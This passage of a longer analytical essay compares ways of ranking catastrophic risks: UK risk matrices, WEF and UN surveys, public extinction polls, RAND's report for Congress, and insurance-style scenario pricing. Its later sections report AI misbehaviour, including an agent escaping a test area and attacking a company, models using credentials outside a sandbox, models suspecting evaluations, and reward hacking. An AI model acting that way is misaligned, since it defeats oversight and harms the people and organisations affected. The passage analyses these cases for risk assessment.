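The UK's logarithmic bands limit how wrong the ranking can be. Away from the open-ended bands at the edges, two hazards in the same cell can differ in expected deaths by a factor of up to about 25. But if one hazard's likelihood and impact scores add up to at least two more than another's, its expected deaths are always higher. A reader can therefore trust large differences in total score on most of the grid, but not small ones. This holds only when deaths are the only harm counted, and combining seven kinds of harm makes the order less reliable.

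### The planning defense

Defenders of risk matrices say critics expect too much precision from them. Julian Talbot (2018) accepts that the matrices have many limitations but says they encourage robust discussion, which is sometimes more useful than the rating itself. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) criticises the matrices but acknowledges that they appeal to people who have little data.

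This defense suits the UK register fairly well. The government chooses a representative set of emergencies, rather than listing every possible one, and prepares for the consequences that many of them share, such as mass casualties or the loss of essential services. The Royal Academy of Engineering's *Building resilience*, from an external review that the government commissioned in 2021, explains that departments and local emergency planners use the assessment to write response plans and build capabilities. A planner who needs emergency water supplies can learn more from the description of a scenario than from its exact position. The order of P and Q also matters little if both would need the same ambulances.

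However, the government's 2026 guide claims more for the register, saying that its standardized scales let people "compare different threats accurately and prioritise their actions". Planners who set priorities this way are using the grid as a ranking, so Cox's objection applies to them. Cox also pointed out that little research had tested whether matrices improve decisions, so the claim that they help planners also lacks much evidence.

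### Events above the top band

The highest band on the impact scale covers everything above 1,000 deaths. Covid-19 killed more than 200,000 people in the UK, but an event that killed 2,000 would get the same score for deaths, as would human extinction. If the government added further bands, each covering five times as many deaths as the last, the death of everyone in the UK would score 11 and the death of all 8 billion people on Earth would score 14.

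Likelihood alone determines the order of events in the top impact band. Suppose one event has a 10% chance of killing 1,500 people in the UK, and another has a 1.5% chance of killing all 69 million. The first would rank higher on the grid, although its expected deaths are 150 and the second's are about 1 million. Even an assessor who gave extinction no extra weight for being permanent would have to reject this order. Any rating scale with a highest grade can have the same problem, including those in the World Economic Forum and United Nations risk surveys.

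The likelihood scale similarly does not distinguish between very low probabilities. An extinction risk of 1 in 1,000 and one of 1 in a billion would both score 1 for likelihood and 5 for impact, so they would share a cell despite differing by a factor of a million. Many extinction scenarios would not be scored at all, because departments leave out highly unlikely extremes.

More bands would help officials decide how much to spend on prevention, because preventing an event is worth far more if it would kill 8 billion people than if it would kill 2,000. They would not help emergency services much, because those services could not respond to an event that killed everyone, and most of their preparations for a very large disaster would be the same whether it killed 100,000 people or 1 million.

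## The World Economic Forum and United Nations risk surveys

Officials place each emergency on the UK's grid by estimating how likely it is and how much harm it would do. The World Economic Forum, which runs the annual meeting in Davos, and the United Nations (UN) rank global risks by asking people for their opinions. Each surveyed about 1,300 people for a ranking published in 2026, and both rankings include AI. AI's place in the Forum's ranking varies from 5th to 30th, depending on which years the question covers.

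### The Forum's three horizons

The World Economic Forum published its *Global Risks Report 2026*, the 21st in an annual series, in January 2026. The report uses a survey that the Forum ran in August and September 2025, well before the incidents with AI agents that the UK's AI minister described to Parliament in 2026. Of the 1,302 respondents, 38% worked in business and 24% in academia. Most of the others came from civil society, governments and international organizations.

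The survey covered 33 risks. For 2026, respondents chose the one risk they thought "most likely to present a material crisis on a global scale". The Forum's description of its methods, *Global Risks Perception Survey 2025-2026* (2026), explains that for 2028 and 2036, respondents instead rated the "likely impact (severity)" of each risk over two and ten years, on a scale from 1 (low) to 7 (high). The Forum ranked the risks for those years by their average ratings.

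| Risk | 2026 (share who chose it) | 2028 | 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adverse outcomes of AI technologies | 8th (4%) | 30th | 5th |
| State-based armed conflict | 2nd (14%) | 5th | 12th |
| Biological, chemical or nuclear weapons or hazards | 22nd (1%) | 28th | 20th |
| Extreme weather events | 3rd (8%) | 4th | 1st |
| Critical change to Earth systems | 13th (2%) | 24th | 3rd |
| Infectious diseases | 26th (1%) | 27th | 22nd |

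"Geoeconomic confrontation", which covers sanctions, tariffs and similar measures, came first for both 2026 and 2028.

AI's fall from 8th to 30th does not mean that respondents expect it to become less dangerous after 2026, because the two ranks were calculated differently. About 50 people, or 4% of respondents, chose AI for 2026, and the other 1,250 or so did not have to give any view of it. A risk can rank high in such a vote if a small group is very worried about it. The average for 2028 includes everyone who rated AI, whether worried or not.

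The rise from 30th to 5th is more informative because the question and the scale were the same for both years. AI gained more places than any other risk, and its average score rose from 3.50 to 5.28. *Global Risks 2026-2036* (2026), the Forum's chapter on the survey results, offers two explanations for the low rank in 2028. Respondents may think the dangers of AI are still fairly distant, or may see them as part of more current risks, such as armed conflict and misinformation. The first explanation fits the later rise better, since AI will presumably still overlap with war and misinformation in 2036. AI's rank also rose a little because other risks dropped. Geoeconomic confrontation fell from 1st to 19th, and it was the only risk that respondents expected to become less severe.

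### The UN's 28 risks

The UN's second *Global Risk Report* came out on 15 September 2026. Readers can compare it with the first, United Nations (2024), which used a survey from early 2024. Respondents to the 2024 survey rated how likely each of 28 risks was to harm a large portion of humanity by 2050, and how severe the effects would be if it did, both from 1 to 7. The UN combined the two ratings into an "importance" score, apparently by multiplying them, which would make the maximum 49. Respondents also estimated when each risk would materialize and rated how well multilateral institutions could identify it, reduce its likelihood and limit the damage.

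According to the United Nations, failure to act on climate change ranked as the most important risk in both 2024 and 2026. Concern about AI and other frontier technologies rose sharply. Biorisks (disease outbreaks of any origin) and new pandemics fell in importance more than any other risks.

Large-scale war rose 16 places in imminence, the largest increase for any risk. Xinhua's *Fear for major war grows sharply as imminent global risk* (2026) reports that 36% of respondents expected such a war within one year and 76% within seven. Biorisks fell 8 places, apparently also in imminence, and biodiversity decline fell 17.

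AI and frontier technologies ranked 24th of the 28 risks for preparedness, so respondents thought multilateral institutions were better prepared for 23 of the others. Because this ranking reflects views of institutions, a small danger could rank just as low if nobody had prepared for it. AI ranked 21st in 2024, but the change is too small to mean much. Its preparedness score that year was 4.1, only slightly below the average of 4.3 for all risks. Each respondent rated preparedness for only five randomly assigned risks, which gives about 200 ratings per risk. If individual ratings typically differed from the average by 1.5 points, chance could easily have moved a score by 0.1.

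### Recent events and the choice of respondents

Respondents' fears tend to follow the news. Geoeconomic confrontation rose eight places to first in the Forum's two-year ranking after a year of trade disputes. Pandemics fell in the UN survey as Covid-19 receded. They were among the ten most important risks in several regions in 2024 but in none by 2026, though a new pandemic had not obviously become less likely. allAfrica's *World Fears Major War More Than Any Other Global Risk* (2026) summarizes a similar warning in the UN report, that environmental risks that slipped down the list have become less visible but no less dangerous.

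It is harder to tell whether the rankings of war and AI reflect media attention or evidence. Someone who became more afraid of war between 2024 and 2026 may have had good reasons. In the Forum's 2022 survey, the only technological risks in the top ten were cyber insecurity, 7th on the two-year list, and adverse technological advances, 8th on the ten-year list. World Economic Forum's *Global risks in 2026 and over the past 5 years* (2026) shows three on the 2026 ten-year list: misinformation in 4th place, AI in 5th and cyber insecurity in 8th. By then AI was in the news far more and had also become far more capable, and respondents may have been reacting to either change or both.

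The results also depend on who answers. In the UN's first survey, 46% of respondents came from Europe and North America. Only 7% came from Central and Southern Asia, where about a quarter of humanity lives. AI was among the ten most important risks in Eastern and South-Eastern Asia and in North Africa and Western Asia, but these two regions together supplied less than 15% of the sample. If the UN had weighted the answers by population, AI might have ranked higher than 17th.

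Public polling shows similar regional differences. The Munich Security Index, which the consultancy Kekst CNC (2026) produces with the Munich Security Conference, covers the G7 countries, Brazil, India, China and South Africa. People in the G7 worried most about cyberattacks, economic or financial crises and disinformation, while those in the other four countries worried most about climate change, extreme weather and inequality. Rankings also differed by age in the World Economic Forum's survey, where respondents under 30 ranked biological, chemical or nuclear weapons 10th over ten years, compared with 20th in the whole sample. Only 11% of the sample was under 30, so a younger panel could have produced a noticeably different list.

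### What counts as "AI"

Neither survey has an item for AI misalignment. The Forum's AI item covers any negative consequence of advances in AI, intended or not, for "individuals, businesses, ecosystems and/or economies". Its report calls loss of control to AI systems the "ultimate threat" to societies and describes power shifting gradually from people to machines, but most of its AI chapter is about unemployment, loss of purpose and military accidents. A respondent who expected mass unemployment and one who expected human extinction could both have given AI a 7.

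The UN's item is broader still, because it combines AI with "frontier technologies". The *UN Global Risk Report* defines the item in its annex, with inequality, bias, conflict and misinformation as examples of the harm. But inequality, large-scale war, misinformation and the concentration of power through technology also have their own entries. Respondents who had already rated misinformation may or may not have counted it again under AI.

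The Forum's results suggest that combining AI with other frontier technologies, as the UN does, could greatly affect the UN's results. The Forum lists the two separately, and over a ten-year horizon AI ranked 5th while other frontier technologies, such as quantum computing, ranked 25th. A respondent with the same opinions who had to give both a single score would probably choose one in between.

The other dangers are no easier to match across the two lists. The Forum groups nuclear weapons with biological and chemical ones. In the UN's survey, a nuclear war would fall under both large-scale war and weapons of mass destruction, and a new pandemic would also count as a biorisk. The survey's climate item describes a failure to act, which 70% of respondents in 2024 said was already happening. People naturally rate something as likely if they think it has begun, so the wording may partly explain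 why climate change ranks first.

### Averages without probabilities

For the two- and ten-year periods, the Forum asked respondents to rate only the severity of each risk, but the results suggest that they also considered its likelihood. Online harms ranked 12th for 2028, far above biological, chemical or nuclear weapons at 28th. Hardly anyone can believe that online harms would do more damage than a nuclear war, so many respondents must have given the weapons a low score because they thought a disaster involving them was unlikely. The Forum has only the combined judgment, so nobody can work out how likely or how severe respondents thought such a disaster would be.

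An average can also hide a serious disagreement. Suppose 90 of 100 people give AI a 3 because they expect some lost jobs and fraud, and the other 10 give it a 7 because they expect human extinction. The average is 3.4, so AI ranks below a moderate risk that everyone scores 4, and the ranking doesn't show that a tenth of the panel expects extinction.

The UN did ask about likelihood, but its ratings are not probabilities either. A respondent might think there is a 1% chance that AI will kill everyone by 2050, and rate this "extremely unlikely" (1) and as severe as possible (7). Multiplying the two ratings gives a score of 7. If the same person considers misinformation certain (7) and moderately harmful (4), its score is 28, four times as high, even though a 1% chance of 8 billion deaths is 80 million expected deaths. As on the UK's grid, a far smaller chance would get the same likelihood rating.

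The ratings are also only ordinal, so multiplying them does not give an expected loss. The highest possible product is 49 times the lowest, but real risks can differ by a factor of millions. The average scores were even closer together. In 2024, war ranked 10th with a score of 32.6, biorisks 11th with 32.3, new pandemics 12th with 32.1 and AI 17th with 31.0, so a small change in the answers can move a risk several places.

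### A record of priorities

The surveys are more useful as a record of what influential people worry about. The United Nations argues that perceptions reflect what people value and help determine which policies they will support. Even a perfect estimate of a risk will not lead to action if the people who control budgets think the risk is minor. The first survey's scores also affected the UN's plans. After respondents rated misinformation as both very important and poorly prepared for, the Secretary-General promised a team to strengthen the UN's response to it.

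The surveys also include harms that a death count would miss, such as inequality and the collapse of the rule of law. The organizers repeat most of the questions, so they can show when priorities change, although some of the change may come from a different mix of respondents. The results are also useful as a warning. If pandemics are losing attention only because Covid-19 is receding, governments may cut preparations they will need later.

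The World Economic Forum also surveys more than 11,000 business leaders in 116 economies, asking them to name the five biggest threats to their own country over the next two years. AI came first in three countries and was among the top five in 20. It ranked only 30th in the main survey over the same two years, but a business leader may consider AI a pressing national problem, perhaps because of its effect on jobs, without expecting it to do severe damage worldwide.

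### Public polls on extinction

Some polls of the general public ask directly about extinction. Rethink Priorities (2024), a research organization, asked people in the UK to name the three most likely causes of human extinction over the next century, without giving them a list to choose from. Climate change came up in 58% of answers, nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction in 42%, pandemics in 37%, natural disasters in 10% and AI in 9%.

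The public ranks risks differently from the Forum's respondents, much as it ranked them differently from EPA staff in 1987. The Forum's panel ranked AI well above infectious diseases over ten years, while four times as many Britons named pandemics as named AI. However, the Forum asked about severity in general and Rethink Priorities asked only about extinction, so the two groups may disagree less than their rankings suggest.

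The format of a poll matters as well. When people must name threats themselves, they may leave out one that they would have chosen from a list. In an earlier poll, YouGov asked Americans how concerned they were that each of nine threats would end humanity. Two-thirds were at least somewhat concerned about nuclear weapons, 53% about a pandemic and 52% about climate change. AI came fifth, behind all three, with a share between 42% and 52%, which is several times the British figure. The difference in nationality may explain part of the gap, but respondents could also say they were concerned about far more than three threats.

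The order of the leading threats is less stable. In August 2025 YouGov asked 1,128 American adults to select up to three threats "most likely to cause human extinction". Nuclear war led with 55%, followed by climate change with 34% and a pandemic with 26%, whereas climate change had led in the UK.

Questions about concern are also ambiguous. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *Don't worry, there's still time to polarize it* criticizes YouGov's wording for not making clear whether people should consider how likely the outcome is. Someone who thinks AI has almost no chance of ending humanity could reasonably answer "not concerned" because it is so unlikely, or "very concerned" because it would be so terrible.

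Even people who consider extinction likely may not treat it as a priority. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes a poll of 3,008 registered American voters, taken between 29 May and 3 June 2026, in which 27% thought humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI, but only 6% named AI as one of their top two issues. Some of the 27% may think politicians can do nothing about it, or that it will happen long after they are dead. Others may have meant something much weaker by "likely" than a forecaster who has to give a percentage would.

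## RAND's assessment of six catastrophes for the US Congress

In December 2022, seeking estimates from experts, the US Congress passed the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, which orders the government to assess dangers that could seriously set back civilization. The research organization RAND did the work for the Department of Homeland Security. Its report, *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024), describes AI, asteroids and comets, climate change, nuclear war, pandemics and supervolcanoes under the same headings but does not rank them.

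### What Congress asked for

Senators Rob Portman, a Republican, and Gary Peters, a Democrat, introduced the original bill, the *Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022* (2022). Congress enacted a version of it six months later within a much larger defense act. The U.S. Code requires the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) to coordinate the assessment with officials from across the government, including the Treasury, NASA and the Environmental Protection Agency. They had a year to report to Congress, and must do so again every ten years. RAND's newsletter *Assessing Global Catastrophic Risk* (2024) announced the finished study on 31 October 2024, about ten months after the deadline.

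The act defines existential and global catastrophic risk, as well as the threats that could lead to them. A threat qualifies if it could cause "systemic failure or destruction of critical infrastructure" or significant harm to civilization, even if it would not kill large numbers of people. Congress did not name AI in its examples but referred to "emerging technologies", which Willis and colleagues took to mean AI and synthetic biology. They covered synthetic biology under pandemics, leaving AI as its own category.

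The act also calls for a strategy to protect civilians in a catastrophe and a national exercise to test it, but RAND's task was only the assessment.

### The common template

Henry Willis, who had worked with Russell Lundberg on ranking ten homeland security hazards, led the project with Anu Narayanan. Baruch Fischhoff, who helped develop the Carnegie Mellon method, was one of the two peer reviewers. Despite this experience, RAND held no ranking sessions. Instead, a separate team of one to three researchers searched the unclassified literature on each hazard. In the Carnegie Mellon workshops, by contrast, every participant compared all the hazards, so a participant's leniency or strictness applied to all of them.

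Each team covered the same topics: the worst consequences, what makes them larger or smaller, how likely they are, how the risk will change in the next decade, and how good the evidence is. The teams divided consequences into four kinds: deaths, unstable ecosystems, unstable societies and "reduced human capability", which includes people's health and their control over their surroundings. They rated deaths in broad bands, from "millions or fewer" to "billions or more", and described most other harms in words.

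This list covers harms that DALYs miss, such as a permanent dictatorship. But Willis and colleagues gave no rule for combining the four kinds of harm, so their assessment gives no overall ranking of hazards that cause different mixes of harm.

Congress had asked for expert estimates of likelihood, but Willis and colleagues gave two reasons for not making probabilities the center of their work. The first was that evidence about most of the hazards is so sparse that they would have little confidence in any figure, even one from a structured survey of experts. Sparse evidence is a better reason to give a wide range than to give no estimate, because an official who has to set a budget will use some probability anyway, perhaps without noticing. The second reason, which is harder to rebut, was that the six hazards arise in such different ways that comparing them by probability "would submerge more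 information than it would reveal". A reader who saw only "1% a year" for two hazards would not know that one figure came from thousands of observations and the other from somebody's intuition.

### The estimates, hazard by hazard

Willis and colleagues did give likelihoods where they thought the evidence allowed it. The 30-year figures here follow from their rates by simple arithmetic:

| Hazard | Likelihood according to RAND | Chance within 30 years | Worst consequences | Next decade |
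|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroid about 30 meters wide | Once in about 100 years | 26% | Devastation of a city | Constant or decreasing |
| Asteroid about 300 meters wide | Once in about 100,000 years | 0.03% | Devastation of a country | Constant or decreasing |
| Asteroid about 3 kilometers wide | Once in about 10 million years | 0.0003% | Possible human extinction | Constant or decreasing |
| Supervolcano | Once in about 15,000 years | 0.2% | Damage to ecosystems, followed by deaths and unstable societies | Constant |
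| Nuclear war | From negligible to over 80% this century | No single figure | Hundreds of millions killed directly and billions indirectly | Increasing |
| Climate change | Less than 1% for warming above 4°C | No figure | Deaths, disruption and damage to ecosystems | Increasing |
| Pandemic | No overall figure | No figure | Mass death and illness | Increasing |
| AI | "Deeply uncertain" | No figure | Worse versions of other catastrophes, and loss of human control | Increasing |

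Only asteroids and supervolcanoes have figures that can be ranked. Geologists can date old eruptions and craters, and elections, treaties and new inventions don't affect volcanoes or asteroids. The other four hazards depend heavily on what people decide to do, and they are the four that RAND expects to get worse. A ranking based on the available figures would therefore leave out four of the six hazards that worried Congress.

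The label "increasing" is also less informative for AI than for the other catastrophes. Willis and colleagues used it for AI in their table of trends, but they also wrote that uncertainties make it hard to determine with any confidence how the risk from AI will change. They seem to have reasoned that more capable and more widely used systems can do more damage, which is sensible but does not show how much the risk will grow.

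For each hazard, the teams listed ways to prevent it, limit the damage and recover. For nuclear war, they suggested bomb shelters and food stocks. For AI, they also left the cell on limiting the damage blank and marked recovery as not applicable, because they did not know what people would be recovering from.

### What the evidence consists of

Pandemics have the best documented history. Willis and colleagues cite at least 11 serious viral outbreaks since the early 1900s. They estimate a 3% chance in any year of an influenza pandemic like the swine flu of 2009, a 1% chance of one that kills nearly 6 million people or more, and a less than 0.02% chance of one with at least the death rate of 1918.

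That last figure is somewhat suspect because it implies that a pandemic as bad as the one in 1918 happens less than once in 5,000 years. If the chance had always been so low, there would have been only about a 2% chance of even one such pandemic from 1918 onward. Modern medicine may well have reduced the danger, but we can't tell by how much from the outbreak record alone.

The record also mostly covers natural outbreaks, with some evidence about laboratory accidents. The 1977 flu pandemic, which killed about 700,000 people, may have begun with a laboratory accident or a failed vaccine trial, and another study found 71 accidental or deliberate exposures to highly infectious pathogens between 1975 and 2016. Willis and colleagues found little evidence about deliberately engineered pandemics. An attacker would have to obtain a pathogen, process it, turn it into a weapon, plan an attack and carry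 it out, and a failure at any step would probably prevent it.

Nuclear war between two nuclear powers has never happened, so analysts rely on near misses, such as the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, and on expert judgment of how easily each could have ended in war. Analysts who agree on the history can still differ by a factor of ten in their estimates. If, for example, such a crisis occurred every 25 years, an analyst who expected one in four to end in nuclear war would estimate the risk at 1% a year, and one who expected one in 40 to do so would estimate it at 0.1%.

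The mathematician Martin Hellman, whom Willis and colleagues cite, estimates the risk of nuclear war at about 1% a year, with a range of 0.3% to 3%. Over the 30 years that Congress asked about, this comes to 26% (9% to 60%). The absence of nuclear war since the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949 hardly narrows the range. The chance of getting through those 77 years without one would be 46% if the annual risk were 1%, and 93% if it were 0.1%. Only the top of Hellman's range looks doubtful, because at 3% a year the chance would be about 10%.

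The consequences of nuclear war are much better understood than its likelihood, because physicists have tested the weapons. Scientists can estimate what it would take to cause extinction. In one worst case that Willis and colleagues consider, 50 bombs of about the size used on Hiroshima hit every city of at least 10 million people. The fires would put less than 165 million tonnes of soot into the upper atmosphere, compared with between 750 million and 2,500 million tonnes from the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs.

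The RAND team concluded that nuclear war is unlikely to cause human extinction unless somebody builds and uses weapons for that purpose. The report's summary table omits this condition and lists extinction as a possible result of ecological damage. Anyone who ranked the hazards from the summary alone would probably place nuclear war too high as a cause of extinction. RAND's table of nuclear estimates also misreports the philosopher Toby Ord's figure for existential catastrophe, listing it as 0.01% instead of 0.1% (1 in 1,000).

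Scientists have physical models and long series of measurements for climate change. Willis and colleagues reproduce United Nations Environment Programme estimates of warming this century, based on current policies and pledges. The estimates are a 7% chance of 1.5–2°C, a 73% chance of 2–3°C, a 19% chance of 3–4°C, and a 1% chance of more than 4°C. Nobody can produce a comparable distribution for nuclear war or AI.

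But a ranking needs estimates of harm, and these are much less certain than the physics of warming. One projection put extra deaths from climate change at 250,000 a year by the middle of the century, and a more recent one put them at 529,000, with an upper limit of 736,000. Most economic studies suggest that climate change will reduce global income by 1% to 2% by 2100, but a few suggest more than 50%. Models of harvests failing in several of the world's main farming regions at once give annual probabilities from 0.25% to 50%, depending on the crops and regions.

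No past AI catastrophe exists from which to calculate a base rate, and Willis and colleagues found little rigorous modeling either. They cite surveys in which machine learning researchers estimated the chance that advanced AI would have an "extremely bad" long-run effect, such as human extinction. The median answer was 5% in 2016 and again in 2022, and 2% in a slightly different survey in 2019. These figures cannot fill RAND's empty cell, because the survey question had no time limit and included bad outcomes other than extinction. In the forecasting tournament they also cite, forecasters answered questions about specific years.

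Willis and colleagues at RAND said there was "no compelling evidence" that AI could take over from humans within 30 years, and called such scenarios "thought exercises". This may be a fair account of the evidence in 2024, but readers could easily mistake it for an estimate that the risk is small. The team warns elsewhere that low confidence is not the same as low probability. They also wrote when GPT-4 was a leading large language model, and the systems of 2026 are far more capable.

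The AI chapter is stronger when it asks what a very capable system would do to cause a catastrophe. An assessor can follow each step of a nuclear war from the launch to the deaths, and a skeptic can reasonably ask for the same account of an AI takeover. A general claim that a superior intelligence would find a way will not satisfy everyone. But if a system plans better than the assessor, the assessor's failure to think of a workable plan is only weak evidence that there is none.

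### A rough ranking that RAND did not make

The figures for pandemics, nuclear war and climate change allow a crude comparison by expected deaths. The estimate for nuclear war assumes 300 million deaths, since Willis and colleagues say only "hundreds of millions". The higher estimate for influenza assumes that one pandemic per century kills people at the lower of RAND's death rates for 1918, which would mean about 89 million deaths today.

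| Hazard | What the range is based on | Expected deaths per year |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | An annual risk of 0.3% to 3% | 900,000 to 9 million |
| Climate change | Projections for about 2050 | 250,000 to 736,000 |
| Pandemic influenza | A 1% annual risk of 6 million deaths, up to one pandemic like 1918 per century | 60,000 to 890,000 |
| AI | No usable rate | No figure |

Nuclear war ranks first only for people who accept Hellman's range. At an annual risk of 0.1%, the expected toll would be 300,000 deaths a year, which is within the range for climate change. It is unclear whether climate change or influenza ranks higher. The ranking omits engineered pathogens and the indirect deaths from a nuclear war, which could number in the billions.

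The table also sets a steady annual toll from climate change beside a rare disaster. Willis and colleagues had this sort of difference in mind when they refused to reduce the hazards to one number. The difficulty is worse for some hazards than for others. Reasonable people could disagree by a factor of ten or so about three of them, but no one can fill in the last column for AI without first deciding what to believe about AI risk as a whole.

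### AI as a cause of other catastrophes

Even a good estimate of the risk from AI would be hard to compare with the others because AI, unlike an asteroid, has "no inherent kinetic or physical effect", in RAND's words. Willis and colleagues compare it to pouring gas on a fire. Their chapter has separate sections on nuclear war, pandemics, environmental damage and the disruption of social and economic systems before it discusses the possibility that AI could disempower humanity.

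RAND describes three main ways AI could lead to nuclear war. The simplest, which it considers the least likely, is that a badly designed system with access to nuclear weapons sets one off without anyone intending it. A much more likely route, in its view, is that an AI system wrongly reports an incoming attack, and a human leader believes it and retaliates. The third is that a government trusts its AI and sensors to find all of an enemy's missiles, and starts a war because it thinks it can destroy them first. This could happen even if the AI system doesn't malfunction, as long as someone trusts it too much.

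AI could contribute to pandemics mainly by helping people design a pathogen. Willis and colleagues describe researchers who changed a drug-discovery system to reward toxicity and got designs for new chemical weapons. Someone would still have to make the molecules, which the RAND team considered a serious barrier. A RAND exercise also found that the language models of the time gave would-be attackers little useful help, but such a result goes out of date as the models improve.

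AI would cause an environmental catastrophe more slowly. A system told to maximize farm output might speed up deforestation if nobody had included the value of forests in its goal. Willis and colleagues judge that AI is about as likely to cause a global environmental catastrophe as humans are, "which seems high as it is". For infrastructure, they describe how attackers could overload a power grid by sending out fake discounts that lead people to use electricity at the busiest time. They also note that faulty trading software cost the firm Knight Capital $440 million in one day in 2012.

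A list of separate hazards will hide most of the harm from AI if that harm arrives through other hazards. It is unclear, for example, where to count a pathogen designed with AI. AI may also change how likely an existing hazard is. Suppose the risk of nuclear war would be 1% a year without AI and is 1.2% with it, and a war would kill 300 million people. AI then adds 600,000 expected deaths a year, all counted under nuclear war. Even after a war, historians might never be able to tell whether it would have happened without AI.

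A separate total for AI would also have problems. If a war required both a false alarm from an AI system and a policy of launching missiles within minutes, removing either would prevent it. An assessor could therefore correctly attribute all the deaths to AI and also all of them to the launch policy. Both totals would help in deciding what to change, but adding them together would count the same deaths twice.

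AI could also reduce some hazards, for example by speeding up vaccine development or tracking asteroids. Willis and colleagues use "net risk" to mean the risk left after subtracting a technology's benefits and the effects of any precautions. AI could reduce pandemic deaths on net even if it helps some attackers. A regulator would still want to know about the attackers, because it could restrict dangerous uses while letting a vaccine program keep its AI tools.

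None of these totals would measure misalignment alone, since they would also include mistakes and malicious use. The RAND team found the least evidence for the route through disempowerment, which relies most directly on misalignment.

### Misaligned behavior and developers' ratings

RAND had small examples of misalignment to draw on in 2024. In a 2017 experiment, Paul Christiano and colleagues trained a robot hand to grab a ball and rewarded it whenever a human observer thought it had succeeded. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the ball, which looked like grabbing. Nobody could have been hurt, but the system earned its reward without doing what its trainers wanted.

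The evidence from 2026 concerns much more capable systems, and some of it comes from outside the laboratory. The agent that escaped from OpenAI's test area and attacked the company Hugging Face is evidence for one step in the argument for catastrophe, that a capable system may do harmful things its developers did not intend. The incident provides little evidence about the later steps, such as whether a system could keep control of important resources once people tried to stop it.

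Developers also test for such behavior and publish ratings. In November 2026, Anthropic rated the risk of unsafe high-stakes behavior from its new model Claude Mythos 5.2 as "low". *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026) gives some of the test results. In a sandbox (a closed test environment) that Anthropic had deliberately weakened, Mythos 5.2 used files or login details from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5.

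The 3.1% figure is the share of artificial scenarios in which the model broke a rule, so it can't be ranked directly against other risks. To convert it into expected deaths, an assessor needs to know how often similar opportunities to break a rule arise in real use, and how often a breach leads to disaster. With 1,000 such opportunities a year, the model would commit 31 breaches. If one breach in a million led to the death of all 8 billion people, the expected toll would be about 250,000 deaths a year. If it were one in 10 billion, the toll would be about 25. The test measures only how often the model breaks a rule, while the result depends almost entirely on how often a breach leads to disaster, which nobody has measured.

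The test result may not carry over to real use. Mythos 5.2 more often voiced suspicion that it was being tested than other recent Claude models did, and Anthropic acknowledges that this makes the model's real-world behavior harder to predict. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, the UK AI Security Institute (2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. The model could have behaved well because it suspected a test, and the 3.1% doesn't show whether it would behave worse or just as well when it doesn't suspect one.

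The word "low" is no easier to convert, because it is a grade on an ordinal scale, like those in other companies' safety frameworks, and it applies to one model. Congress asked about the next 30 years, which will include many models from many developers. If 50 models each carried an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, every developer might honestly call its model low-risk, but the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 5%. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the rating, although it publishes unflattering results, such as the 39% for Mythos 5, which counts somewhat in its favor.

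Such ratings are useful for comparing models that have taken the same test and for noticing when a new model is worse. They could also improve RAND's account of the quality of the evidence on AI. But they do not supply the missing likelihood, and an assessor who translated "low" into a probability such as 1 in 1,000 would be making up the number.

### Pricing written scenarios

*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) makes a more ambitious proposal, which is to apply methods from insurance to AI. Insurers often have to price disasters that have not happened yet. Under a US terrorism insurance program, which the paper uses as a model, the government sends insurers detailed fictional attacks and asks what they would have to pay. One describes a car bomb in Atlanta with 100 pounds of explosive and a radioactive metal, and gives the street corner, the time and the wind direction.

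Carpenter and colleagues start from a problem worse than missing probabilities, which is that nobody can list everything that could go wrong with advanced AI. Some of the events that most need a probability are therefore not on anyone's list. By contrast, a drug regulator may not know how likely a new medicine is to damage the liver, but doctors know what liver damage is. Carpenter and colleagues divide possible catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have imagined but not seen, and those that nobody has imagined. A purely historical estimate counts only the first group, so it would put the expected loss from an AI takeover at zero.

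Under the proposal, one team writes detailed scenarios, and a separate team of underwriters estimates how likely each one is and how much it would cost. The teams work independently so that the people who write a frightening scenario do not also judge its probability. Officials then combine the estimates, and the process repeats with new scenarios. Each round should move some events from the unimagined group to the imagined one.

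Carpenter and colleagues' simplest model treats catastrophes as random events that occur at a steady average rate. If N catastrophes happen in a given period, the total loss is Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N, where each Z is the loss from one catastrophe. When the size of each loss doesn't depend on how many catastrophes there are, the expected total is the expected number of catastrophes multiplied by the average loss. A scenario with a 1% annual chance and an average loss of $200 billion would add $2 billion a year to the expected total. They then extend this model to catastrophes that people have imagined but not seen.

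Formulas of this kind can estimate the chance of large incidents from small ones only with a strong assumption about how quickly incidents become rarer as they get bigger. Suppose that AI systems cause ten incidents a year that cost at least $1 million. If incidents become ten times rarer each time the cost rises tenfold, the chance of one that costs at least $1 trillion is 1 in 100,000 a year. If they become only three times rarer, the chance is about 1.4%, more than 1,000 times as high. A few years of data on small incidents would not show which pattern holds for the largest ones, and a takeover might not follow either.

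The comparison with terrorism insurance also has limits. In the Atlanta exercise, insurers estimate the size of their losses, not the chance that somebody will set off the bomb. Underwriters are good at adding up the cost of damaged buildings and medical bills, but they have no special knowledge of whether an AI system will deceive its developers. Insured losses make little sense as a measure of extinction, because nobody would be left to make a claim.

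Carpenter and colleagues want the scenarios to include many causes and possible remedies, so that underwriters can see what would have to go wrong. This should help expose weak links in a story, but more detail can also make a story more convincing while making it less probable, since each detail is one more thing that has to happen. The underwriters would therefore need to price broad families of scenarios and check that the families do not overlap. Even then, the method would only organize judgments better, and Carpenter and colleagues accept that it cannot remove the deepest uncertainty. It seems well worth trying for less extreme events, such as an AI-assisted attack on a power grid.

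### Pielke's commentary and the next assessment

Pielke welcomed the RAND study two weeks after it came out, mainly because it does not treat climate change as an existential risk. He noted that the US president and several federal agencies had called it one, and he worried that concern about climate change could overshadow other dangers. He also praised the government for giving the work to an independent organization, and contrasted this with the National Climate Assessment, which he thought political appointees had influenced.

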